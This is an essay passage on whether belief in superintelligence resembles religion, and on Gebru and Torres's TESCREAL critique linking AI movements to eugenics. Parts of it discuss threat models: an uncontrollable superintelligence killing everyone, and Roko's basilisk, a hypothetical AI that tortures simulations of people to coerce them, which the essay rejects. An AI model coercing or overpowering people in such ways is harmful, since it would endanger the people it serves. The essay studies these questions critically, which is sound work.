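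Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues that people in the technology industry repeat religious patterns because they fear death and want to control what they can't. He makes this argument in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024), using interviews and public statements by people in the industry. Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, told him that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity were "the same thing". Epstein's examples are real but unusual, and few people who work on AI would agree with Cannon.

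Cannon does not regard "religion" as an insult. When the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín called transhumanism a false religion and an "AI death cult", Cannon (2024) wondered in *A False Account of Transhumanism* which religion Gómez-Marín thought was true. Cannon added that people have said the same of every religion large enough to attract critics.

### Apocalypse and extinction

Apocalyptic writers and believers in the singularity both expect a sudden end to history as people have known it. Both groups have also had similar disputes among themselves about whether to hasten it. Moynihan finds that Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, warned against reaching perfection too quickly, because perfection also meant an end. Moynihan compares today's accelerationists to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who tried to become divine at once by throwing off moral restraint.

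The parallel fails on the question of who controls the outcome. In the Book of Revelation, God has already decided how the story ends, and no one can prevent it or get it wrong. Yudkowsky thought the singularity might never happen, and came to think people would probably get it wrong.

Moynihan's more important distinction, which he defended in a 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction, is between apocalypse and extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by punishing the wicked and giving past suffering a purpose. Extinction removes the only creatures known to care about right and wrong, and the universe continues without them. A superintelligence that turned everyone into paperclips would vindicate nobody. Fear of such an extinction is therefore one of the least religious parts of the subject, although journalists often call the people who have it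 a doomsday cult.

The hope for an aligned superintelligence is closer to the Christian pattern. Some people expect it to answer every question and end every serious disagreement, and Moynihan compares this to the old belief in a thousand years of happiness on earth. He thinks no such final state is possible, because reasoning beings will keep revising their values as long as they exist. A person can hope that a superintelligence will cure cancer without expecting it to end history.

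### The chosen few

Many religions promise salvation only to some people, whereas Yudkowsky held that a Singularitarian must want the Singularity to benefit everyone. He compared this to being a libertarian, who must want liberty for society and not only for himself. Someone could become a Singularitarian out of a wish to become a god, but only if everyone would have the same opportunity. Yudkowsky also thought that a superintelligence would be so powerful that differences in human belief would affect the result no more than a pond affects a tidal wave.

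Cryonics fits the parallel with religion better. Its customers pay to be frozen and hope to wake in a better world, while people who mocked them stay dead. But cryonics firms select customers by their willingness to pay, not their virtue, and would gladly accept the people who mocked the idea.

The parallel also holds for how some members saw themselves. A few dozen people on a mailing list believed they understood the most important event in history and that almost everyone else had missed it. Such beliefs can make people arrogant and hard to correct, but they are sometimes right, since the first scientists to worry about a new danger are usually few.

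### Immortality

Belief in superintelligence most closely resembles religion in the hope of surviving death as a computer file. In *Software Immortals*, a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Proudfoot (2012) calls this hope "techno-supernaturalism". She compares Bostrom's description of posthuman life as "surpassing bliss" with what the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote about the world to come. Both said that people can't yet understand the happiness they are going to have. Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler expected future machines to simulate everyone who had ever died. Proudfoot asks why the machines would do this, since they might feel no more obligation to people than people feel to millipedes.

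Her main argument is about identity:

1. Kurzweil and Moravec think a person is a pattern of information, so a copy of the pattern is the same person.
2. Suppose that someone copies Anna's pattern into two machines after her death. One copy lives on the internet and the other in a robot near a distant star.
3. Each copy is Anna, so each must be the same person as the other.
4. But they have different experiences in different places, so they seem to be two people.
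5. So a copy of the pattern is not enough to make someone the same person.

Kurzweil admits that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him, but he still believes that he is a pattern. Proudfoot calls this faith in Voltaire's sense, belief in what appears false to one's own understanding. In a reply printed after her chapter, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen says that identity is vague in ordinary life too and that what matters is continuity. On that view, people might survive the kind of gradual replacement More had suggested, but not copying.

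Proudfoot's argument is a serious problem for anyone who expects to survive by having their mind uploaded to a computer. It does not undermine the hope of curing ageing, which would keep the same bodies alive, and it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Yudkowsky did not count on eternal life either. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him about immortality, and he answered that living for much more than a few trillion years would require physicists to be wrong about the fate of the universe. He said he could not really imagine wanting to live a trillion years, but he wanted to live another day and expected to want the same tomorrow.

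### Judgement and Roko's basilisk

Most accounts of superintelligence have no counterpart to the Last Judgement. A machine that wants people's atoms has no reason to spare the good ones, and a friendly one would try to help everybody. The exception is an argument that a LessWrong member called Roko posted in July 2010 (Epstein says 2011). Readers later named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. In outline, it goes like this:

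1. A friendly superintelligence would prevent a vast number of deaths, so it would want people to have built it as early as possible.
2. People would work harder to build it if they expected to suffer for not helping.
3. So it might punish those who had known this and failed to help, perhaps by torturing exact simulations of them.
4. So everyone who understands the argument should do all they can to build it.

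In this argument, the harm done by delay becomes the machine's own motive for cruelty. Epstein calls the result "AI hell" and says it includes a need to convert every unbeliever. The claim about conversion seems wrong, because the machine would threaten only people who had heard of the argument, which is a reason to keep quiet about it.

The argument is bad. Once the machine exists, torturing people can't make it exist sooner and would waste computing power. The threat could work only if the machine were bound to carry it out and people in the past could reliably predict that it would. There is also no reason to make such threats against anyone who firmly refuses to give in to them.

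Step 4 also has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he exists. The weakness is that a different god might punish them for that belief. Suppose there is a chance *p* of a machine that tortures people who did not help to build it, and a chance *q* of one that tortures people who did. If the torture is equally bad in both cases, helping is safer only when *p* is greater than *q*, and nobody has a good reason to think it is.

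Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned discussion of it for years. According to Epstein, Yudkowsky said that it had caused psychological damage to some readers. He later explained that he had never thought the argument worked, and that he objected because Roko had published something Roko himself believed could hurt people. The ban made the basilisk famous and made LessWrong look like a sect with a forbidden doctrine. Epstein goes further and treats the basilisk as a belief community bigger than Levandowski's church, but he names no group that obeys the argument, only people frightened by it.

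The basilisk is a strange theory of incentives with no spirits or miracles, so its content is not religious. Yet some people lost sleep over it. When a very weak argument frightens intelligent people, something other than its merits probably explains the fear, and centuries of stories about hell are a reasonable guess. This explanation is less useful for beliefs supported by better arguments. *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater* (Isbrücker, 2024) warns that extreme visions of AI may distract people from larger facts about the technology. This applies to critics who are fond of the basilisk as well as to believers.

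### Whether a resemblance to religion makes a belief false

The usual argument against the believers has three steps:

1. Belief in superintelligence is a religion.
2. Religious beliefs are false, or at least have no good evidence for them.
3. So belief in superintelligence is false, or has no good evidence for it.

The argument depends on both definitions of religion, because no single definition makes both steps plausible. Step 1 is plausible if a religion is whatever gives people meaning, community and hope. Step 2 is plausible, to an atheist, if a religion is a belief in supernatural beings. The New Atlantis describes the same mistake about environmentalism, which people thought was a religion and "for that reason alone deeply problematic". Some environmentalists may well revere nature, but that doesn't affect whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

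A more careful critic says only that believers need the belief and would hold it whatever the facts were. Horgan put a version of this to Yudkowsky, calling the singularity an escapist and pseudoscientific fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". If one person in ten would believe in the singularity from fear of death whether or not machines can improve themselves rapidly, finding such a person is no evidence either way. Proudfoot thinks belief in the singularity may relieve the fear of death, but concedes in a footnote that this does not show the belief is false.

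The resemblance to religion does give people a reason to be careful, because many groups have expected the world to change completely within their lifetimes and nearly all of them have been wrong. Suppose someone therefore starts with a 1% chance that the latest group is right, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the group is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%. That is still good reason to worry, even after taking the religious record into account.

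Religious stories might also affect how people rank dangers. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay on the EA Forum, compares predictions by evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It suggests that hidden religious narratives led Toby Ord to exaggerate the danger of AI relative to climate change. This could be true, but the only way to find out is to examine his reasons for thinking AI more dangerous, because if they are good, the narratives did not lead him to exaggerate.

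### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

German philosophers debated a similar question about the whole modern age. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the belief in progress was Christian hope in a secular form. Christians had expected God to bring history to a perfect end, and modern people expected the same from science and politics. Löwith thought this made the belief in progress illegitimate, because people who claimed to rely on reason alone had taken their central idea from a faith they no longer held.

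In 1964 Hans Blumenberg replied that Löwith had the history wrong. In his account, the idea of progress arose as the apocalypse kept failing to arrive and people gradually noticed that their discoveries and inventions were accumulating. But Christianity had also taught people to ask where all of history was going, and they kept asking after they had stopped believing the Christian answer. They used the idea of progress to answer this question, which was too big for it. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation" because a new idea had moved into the place an old one had left empty. He blamed Christianity for promising an answer more than he blamed the idea of progress for replacing it.

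Moynihan applies this to AI. He thinks the idea of existential risk is sound, but that it also neatly fills a gap left by religion. As an example of such a gap, he cites the atheist Bertrand Russell's grief that the universe would eventually run down. Moynihan suggests that Russell felt cheated of eternal life because part of him still expected it. Moynihan thinks he may have made the same mistake at the end of his own book on extinction, where he wrote about the ultimate triumph of mind over nature. He insists that AI could still be extremely dangerous, and that this is a reason to describe the danger without religious distortions.

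Blumenberg's account is more useful here than Löwith's because it lets people keep part of an idea and reject the rest. Early transhumanists often answered two questions in the same paragraph: whether a machine could design a better machine, and whether the universe is meant to fill up with intelligence. The first is a question about computers, and its answer does not depend on the answer to the second, which people learned to ask from religion.

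Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion who wrote about AI for The Immanent Frame in August 2026, recommends using "secular religion" in a similar way. She calls it "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign of where people are making claims about humanity's destiny. She finds such claims in essays by the heads of AI companies: Altman thanks earlier generations for building the scaffolding of progress, and Amodei writes that AI will take humanity faster to where it was already going. Yudkowsky's rule of 2000 would have forbidden this language because such language presents a commercial product as the next stage of history.

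### What separates faith from a forecast

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012), another chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, argues that people who believe in the singularity rely on faith, even if the singularity does eventually happen. The paper compares the singularity to the resurrection of Jesus, since both are momentous, unseen and distant in time. It argues that people can believe in such an event because of a proof, because of strong evidence, or on faith. It finds that Good's argument, even as the philosopher David Chalmers later restated it, is neither a proof nor strong evidence, in part because human minds might be able to do things that no ordinary computer can.

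This is a fair criticism of anyone who is certain about the singularity. But a forecaster only needs to show that something is reasonably likely. If an argument has three premises, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has at least a 51% chance, and believing it to that degree is not faith. Vinge similarly said in his reply to the chapter that proofs are of little use outside mathematics, and that people facing an uncertain future should consider several possibilities and watch for signs of each.

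Bringsjord and his co-authors had themselves proposed one such sign, a machine that could write a program for a given simple mathematical function. Vinge suspected that the computers of 2012 could already do it. AI systems now do this routinely and write much longer programs. So at least part of what was unseen in 2012 can now be seen, and a sceptic who chose that test should now be less sceptical.

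Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a testable version of the religious charge. On his website, The Technium, he listed five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI, including that people can reproduce human intelligence in silicon and that intelligence can expand without limit. If these assumptions had no basis in evidence, he argued, the belief was more like a religious myth. "Religious" here means only that the belief lacks support, so the word adds nothing to his criticism. Thorstad (2024) doesn't rely on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the case for a rapid intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, which is a stronger criticism than a comparison with the Book of Revelation.

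Forecasters should also state what would count against their forecasts. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives an unusually clear example. Modis collected 302 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet, grouped them into 28, and fitted two curves to the pace of change, though he called his data weak. If change was growing exponentially, new milestones would arrive in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and then so quickly that change would become infinite within about two years. If growth was already levelling off, the next milestone would come in about 2033. Change did not become infinite, so the exponential curve was wrong. But many people would count the AI of the 2020s as a milestone, and if they are right, the levelling-off curve was also wrong. Kurzweil complained that Modis had tested a claim Kurzweil never made, because Kurzweil's forecast concerned the price of computing.

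Yudkowsky told Horgan what he would expect to see if AI self-improvement were going to stall. For example, progress in computer chess should have become much harder once programs reached the human level, and it did not. Chess is a narrow game, so this is only modest evidence about intelligence in general, but the result could have counted against his view. He also described worlds in which his institute's work would be unnecessary, such as one where the methods that control weak AIs also work on strong ones, or one where every sufficiently advanced mind is kind.

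Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to a movement awaiting the millennium, because its ultimate goal of human-level intelligence always seems to lie in the future. This delay would be a good sign of faith if AI had made no progress in the meantime. But machines have passed one test after another, and the goal has stayed in the future partly because people have often decided afterwards that the test did not require real intelligence.

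Private conviction is weak evidence for claims about either religion or superintelligence. Yudkowsky gave Horgan the example of Mormons, who expect to feel a burning in the heart if the Book of Mormon is true. If one person in ten would have this feeling after being told to expect it, even if the book were false, the feeling can multiply the odds that the book is true by ten at most. That makes little difference to someone who started at one in a billion. By the same reasoning, the certainty Yudkowsky felt when he first read Vinge was almost no evidence about machines.

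He has since admitted that he was wrong about most of what he believed then. He told Horgan that people who are wrong should say "Oops" and not look for ways in which they were partly right, and that humanity should treat religion the same way. Few prophets revise their beliefs so much, but he has never given up the belief that superintelligence matters more than anything else. A critic who suspects him of faith has the best case there, though AI's progress over the past quarter of a century weakens it.

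## The TESCREAL argument: does the field's ancestry discredit it?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the origins of belief in superintelligence, while critics who call it a religion mostly object to its resemblance to one. In 2023 Gebru and Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Goertzel's hope that people will merge with machines and remake the universe. Rationalism means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

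Gebru had left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, then founded the research institute DAIR. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith and became a transhumanist, which they have said filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). The two coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics, as the introduction to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* explains.

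### The argument in *First Monday*

The journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains its reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The seven movements share members, money and ideas, so they form one bundle.
2. Through transhumanism, the bundle descends from the British and American eugenics of the twentieth century.
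3. Its ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do almost any intellectual task.
4. The eugenicists' prejudices survive in the bundle and affect this work.
5. So the race serves eugenic ideals and harms people whom eugenicists also harmed, and researchers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead.

Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on general AI do not hold these views and do not know how close they are to people who do. They claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build it, which could be true even if most engineers are just doing a job.

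### Whether the seven movements are one

The same people do recur across the movements in the bundle. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians list before Bostrom helped found longtermism and Yudkowsky helped found rationalism. Globaia's digest of the paper lists Thiel, Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, among the rationalists' main funders.

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, grants part of the TESCREAL argument in the best-known reply to it, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (Brennan, 2024). Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval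 peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. An outsider to Silicon Valley might similarly need a word for the beliefs that everyone there takes for granted.

But Brennan thinks Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and some work on preventing engineered pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. The more ideologies the acronym includes, the fewer people are likely to hold them all. Suppose 80% of transhumanists are also Extropians, 80% of those are also singularitarians, and so on. Only 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%, of the transhumanists would then accept all seven.

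James Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh objected to the TESCREAL argument from the left in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They called the bundle idea a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with contradictory principles. Hughes has long wanted public health systems to give everyone access to enhancement, which More's free-market Extropians would have opposed. Bernal, one of the forerunners transhumanists cite most often, was a communist. Hughes and Sennesh discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it in *Are we living in fast times*, a 2025 episode of the politics podcast Bungacast.

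Their examples show that a person can want longer lives and better brains without wanting billionaires to be in charge, but not that left-wing transhumanists are free of eugenics, because many eugenicists were on the left. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many under pressure, and Social Democrats led the government for most of that time.

The first premise therefore holds as a claim about a network of leaders and donors, but not as a claim about a shared creed. The network may be enough for Gebru and Torres's purpose, since a few rich or famous people can influence an industry even if its employees don't share their beliefs.

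### From Galton to Huxley

Francis Galton founded eugenics in the late nineteenth century. As Jaiswal explains, his followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. California alone sterilised some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979. Gebru and Torres call this period the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation, with parents rather than governments making the choices.

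Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He proposed the name "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He still supported eugenics after the Nazis' crimes. In 1946, as the first head of UNESCO, he wrote that the organisation should have eugenics studied carefully so that what was unthinkable might at least become thinkable.

This is good evidence about Huxley, but weaker evidence about the people who built the later movement. More says he coined the word "transhumanism" independently, and he left Huxley off the Extropians' reading list. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not depend on any theory of heredity. Transhumanists do share Huxley's wish to take charge of human evolution, so he is one of their intellectual ancestors. But ideas have many sources, and having a eugenicist among them does not settle what later transhumanists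 believe.

### Bostrom's email and other evidence of racism

Gebru and Torres rely on more than Huxley. Torres's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, makes the claim about descent and separately claims that longtermists today have significant connections with people who have defended or expressed racist and ableist views. The most notorious evidence is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London.

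Bostrom wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, and said that he liked this sentence and thought it was true. He denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly. He worried that most listeners would hear only hatred, and he used a racial slur to show what he thought they would hear. He concluded that he and many others on the list would appreciate such bluntness, but that it might not work with outsiders.

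Torres found the email in 2022 and asked members of the old list whether it was genuine. Bostrom learned of this and published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology. He repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive, but said he would leave experts to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), Torres called the apology perfunctory and found it hard to avoid concluding that Bostrom still believed what he had written. Oxford University investigated. According to a letter that Bostrom put on his website that August, the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

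Torres's conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Bostrom could decline to deny the claim without believing it. But he had once asserted it with confidence, and his apology was the obvious place to say that he had been wrong to do so. Average IQ scores do differ between groups in the United States, but that doesn't show why they differ. If a gardener scatters one packet of seeds over rich and poor soil, the plants on the rich soil will grow taller, although the seeds are the same.

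Torres also cites Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until the species becomes less intelligent. The word "dysgenic" comes from eugenics. Torres leaves out the rest of the entry, in which Bostrom noted that IQ scores had been rising sharply and that evolution was probably too slow to matter before other changes made the question irrelevant. But Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the claim about intelligence and fertility in a 2017 book chapter. They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the vocabulary scores and birth rates of white and nonwhite Americans.

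Torres also quotes a leaked email in which Scott Alexander called "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons, "probably partially correct". Globaia reports that some members of the Extropians list worried in 1996 that the media would call them neo-Nazis. These messages show that a prominent member could express such opinions openly and expect a sympathetic hearing, but they don't show how common the opinions were, because Torres chose the messages from a very large archive.

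An experiment by the Centre for Effective Altruism is more relevant to AI, because it might have affected who received money and attention. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, revealed that the centre had tested a system for scoring people called PELTIV, short for "potential expected long-term instrumental value". A person could earn points for IQ only if it was above 120, as it is for about one person in ten, and someone with an average IQ of 100 would lose points. The system also gave low values to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI. The centre was estimating people's usefulness to its cause, not their moral worth, but such a score makes the two easy to confuse.

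### Whether the bundle drives the race

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that introduces the paper, attributes much of the motivation for making general AI a dominant goal of the field to eugenic ideas. Transhumanists did help start several of the leading companies, but this does not establish that nobody would be racing to build general AI without them.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. One obvious strand is the field's founding ambition, which predates Extropianism by about three decades. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Two years later Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had a program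 called the General Problem Solver. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no known connection with the Extropians, has declared general AI to be its goal. Profit and military rivalry would also give companies and governments strong reasons to build general AI.

Lazar added that scholars have seldom engaged seriously with the idea because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the concept is fairly new and increasingly used. Torres also thought that polemic was "in the eye of the beholder" and that some anger was justified because the movement is so dangerous and often racist. None of this answers the complaint about the missing strands, and the concept's growing use doesn't show that it explains the race.

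Gebru and Torres's most useful criticism of general AI is that engineers cannot design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it should and should not do. If only 20 yes-or-no features of a situation matter, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, combinations to check. They also argue that training such systems uses enormous resources, and that the pollution and the faulty results mostly harm marginalised groups. None of these criticisms depends on who wants general AI or on the field's links to eugenics.

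### Safety advocates and accelerationists

Torres thinks that people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up share one eschatology, or account of humanity's final destiny. In Torres's view, both groups hope to colonise space and fill it with posthumans, and they disagree mainly about whether people are ready to build a superintelligence now. Torres calls this disagreement a family dispute. Effective accelerationism is not in the acronym, but Torres includes it in the bundle.

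Brennan accepts that rationalists may dislike Andreessen partly because they have so much in common. But the two sides disagree about how much AI will change the world, not only about when. By Brennan's account, Andreessen expects it to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Even where the two sides want the same future, they want governments to do opposite things, so it matters a great deal which side governments follow.

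The TESCREAL movements are also less united than Torres suggests. On a Financial Times podcast about the Extropians, both Gebru and Connor Leahy, who co-founded an AI safety company, explained why they worry about the Extropians' continued influence.

### Would even the best outcome be extinction?

Torres's most serious charge is that a superintelligence would end the human species even if its makers succeeded. In the best case, Torres told Religion News Service, "our species is sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". The fuller version is in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reasoning is roughly this:

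1. A superintelligence that nobody can control would probably kill everyone.
2. People who could control one would use it to create posthumans and spread them through the universe.
3. Ordinary humans would have no place in that future and would disappear.
4. So the species ends either way, and nobody should ever build a superintelligence.

Torres distinguishes two meanings of "extinction". In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out, whether or not it leaves successors. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves none. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, and that readers who see "everyone dies" on the cover of their book will assume they mean terminal extinction.

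Good evidence supports part of this. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism, and feared only that the organism would not be better. He told another interviewer that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike minds that cared about one another and had fun, though he added that people do not face this choice. His remark about sacrificing humanity is close to what he had written in 2000 about the "Shiva-Singularity", so it was not a slip. The book's readers might reasonably want to know about it.

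Another quotation is less damning than Torres suggests. Yudkowsky imagined happy beings living in a computer powered by the sun, and said people might clear all the humans off the Earth and "leave the entire place as a park". Torres takes this as a plan to eliminate the species, but Yudkowsky seems to have meant that people would have moved into the computer and might keep the Earth for sentimental reasons. Brennan, who calls Yudkowsky one of the most profoundly anti-death people they have ever met, thinks an upload with Brennan's own memories and personality would still be Brennan. Whether everyone dies in Yudkowsky's scenario depends on whether copying a mind preserves the person, so Torres and Brennan disagree here partly about personal identity, and not only about the value of human life.

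The third step also leaves out the possibility that people will choose to become posthuman. Suppose everyone is free to remain an ordinary human, but 90% of those born human in each generation decide to become something else, and the rest have just enough children to replace themselves. After ten generations, 8 billion × 0.1<sup>10</sup> is less than one person. The species would have ended without anyone killing or forcing anybody. Someone who values *Homo sapiens* for its own sake, as Torres does, will still regard this as a terrible loss, but someone who values the individuals may see nothing wrong with it if their choices were really free. A rich and powerful majority of posthumans could make ordinary human life so difficult that people had no free choice.

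Torres also argues that no one could control a superintelligence for long, since it would keep rewriting itself and each new version would have to be safe. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to wait until someone knows how to build one safely. The two policies might be almost identical for the next few decades. As Brennan points out, Torres criticises Yudkowsky for being willing to enforce a treaty with military strikes, but does not explain how anyone could enforce a moratorium without some threat of force.

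### Living people and possible people

Torres's other complaint is that longtermists would neglect or harm living people for the sake of trillions who may never exist. Gebru and Torres quote Bostrom's observation that, seen from far enough away, a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind". Brennan answers that philosophers routinely discuss repugnant cases to test their principles, and that longtermists treat arguments for killing people to reduce risk by a tiny amount as paradoxes to solve. Few longtermists act on such arguments. They talk of "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads to a conclusion no decent person could accept, though Brennan admits they can't say exactly where to stop.

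Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had earlier raised a similar objection in an essay accusing Torres of misunderstanding longtermism. Torres reprinted the entire essay in *A harmful idea* with corrections inserted, and wrote that Balwit had got almost everything wrong.

Brennan goes too far in the other direction by saying that the disagreement about priorities is really about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Suppose climate change has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people and will otherwise kill 20 million. The extinction risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths if we count only people alive today, so the ordinary harm matters more, but the extinction risk matters far more if we also count trillions of future people. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore spend their money quite differently.

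Brennan also attacks Torres's alternative to the longtermists' future. Torres once proposed slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan replies that premature babies need incubators and that economic growth is the only lasting cure for poverty anyone has found. This is a good objection to Torres's programme, but Torres could still be right about what is wrong with the longtermists' utopia.

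### From shared ancestry to shared content

Descendants can keep some of their ancestors' ideas and drop others, so one has to check them individually:

| Idea in first-wave eugenics | What transhumanists have said or done |
|---|---|
| The state should decide who has children | The World Transhumanist Association condemned the coercion. Asked in 2012 to design a eugenics programme, Yudkowsky suggested taxes and benefits based on a child's expected value to society. |
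| Some races are superior | The Association strongly rejected this. Bostrom wrote in 1996 that one race was more intelligent than another. |
| Intelligence determines how useful a person is | Many in the later movements seem to assume it, and PELTIV turned it into a score. |
| People should improve the next generation's heredity | Most would agree, as long as parents choose. |

The first two ideas did most of the harm, and transhumanists' official statements reject them. Transhumanists most clearly kept the last idea, but it is not obviously wrong. Tay–Sachs disease usually kills children by about age five. Since the 1970s, Ashkenazi Jews, a people the Nazis murdered in the name of racial hygiene, have used voluntary genetic testing to prevent most cases of it in their communities. If wanting healthier descendants made someone a eugenicist in the damning sense, these families would be eugenicists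 too.

But leaving the choice to parents does not remove every danger. In a series of articles on TESCREAL, the University of Fribourg asks who decides what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky has wondered whether having an ordinary child would be ethical once people could have enhanced ones, and compared the ordinary child to a severely disabled one. The comparison assumes that disabled people's lives are a misfortune that parents ought to prevent, which is very close to what the first eugenicists thought. Critics can show this shared idea by quoting Yudkowsky, without mentioning Huxley.

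### When an origin is evidence

Even if an idea did come from eugenicists, it might still be true. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. Galton developed the statistical method of regression while studying heredity, and economists now use it to detect racial discrimination in pay. Madison Grant, whose racist book Hitler admired, helped to found the Save the Redwoods League, but his involvement is no reason to oppose protecting redwoods.

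People can commit the same fallacy against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's rhetoric about millenarianism to theological debates of the early to mid-twentieth century. That may be good history, but it doesn't make their claims false. It would be equally unfair to dismiss Torres as a bitter former member. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres told Sirius that the second paper they published was a critique of transhumanism, so they had doubts before they joined.

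Accelerationists use the same kind of argument. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the man charged with the attack had cited Yudkowsky's influence. Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Yudkowsky condemned the attack. Any influence his writing had on the suspect has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill people.

An idea's origin is evidence when it affects which facts people select or whom they think to ask. During the First World War, American army psychologists tested recruits with questions about American brands and customs. Recent immigrants did badly, and in 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham took this as proof that they came from inferior stock. Anyone who knew who had written the questions had reason to suspect the result and knew where to look for a fault, but still had to find it. Brigham withdrew his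 conclusion in 1930, after accepting that the tests could not support such comparisons.

The history of eugenics is a good reason to check how people in AI use the word "intelligence". Bender (2026), a linguist, calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept based on race science and the idea that a single number can represent a person's abilities. This warning is useful against anyone who treats intelligence as one scale running from mice through humans to gods, or who ranks colleagues by IQ. It has less force against Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and a machine that can outwit its operators is dangerous whatever that skill is called.

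People can also fear an uncontrolled superintelligence without accepting the TESCREAL ideologies. Turing and Wiener expressed versions of this fear before the Extropians existed, and Torres, who rejects all of those ideologies, agrees that such a machine would probably kill everyone.

### Whose harms count as safety

The argument from ancestry is still in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) cites Gebru and Torres and concludes that AI safety researchers' neglect of anti-Black racism is a product of the field's intellectual roots. It also draws on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he stood for all humanity. The paper suggests that in AI, this determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias.

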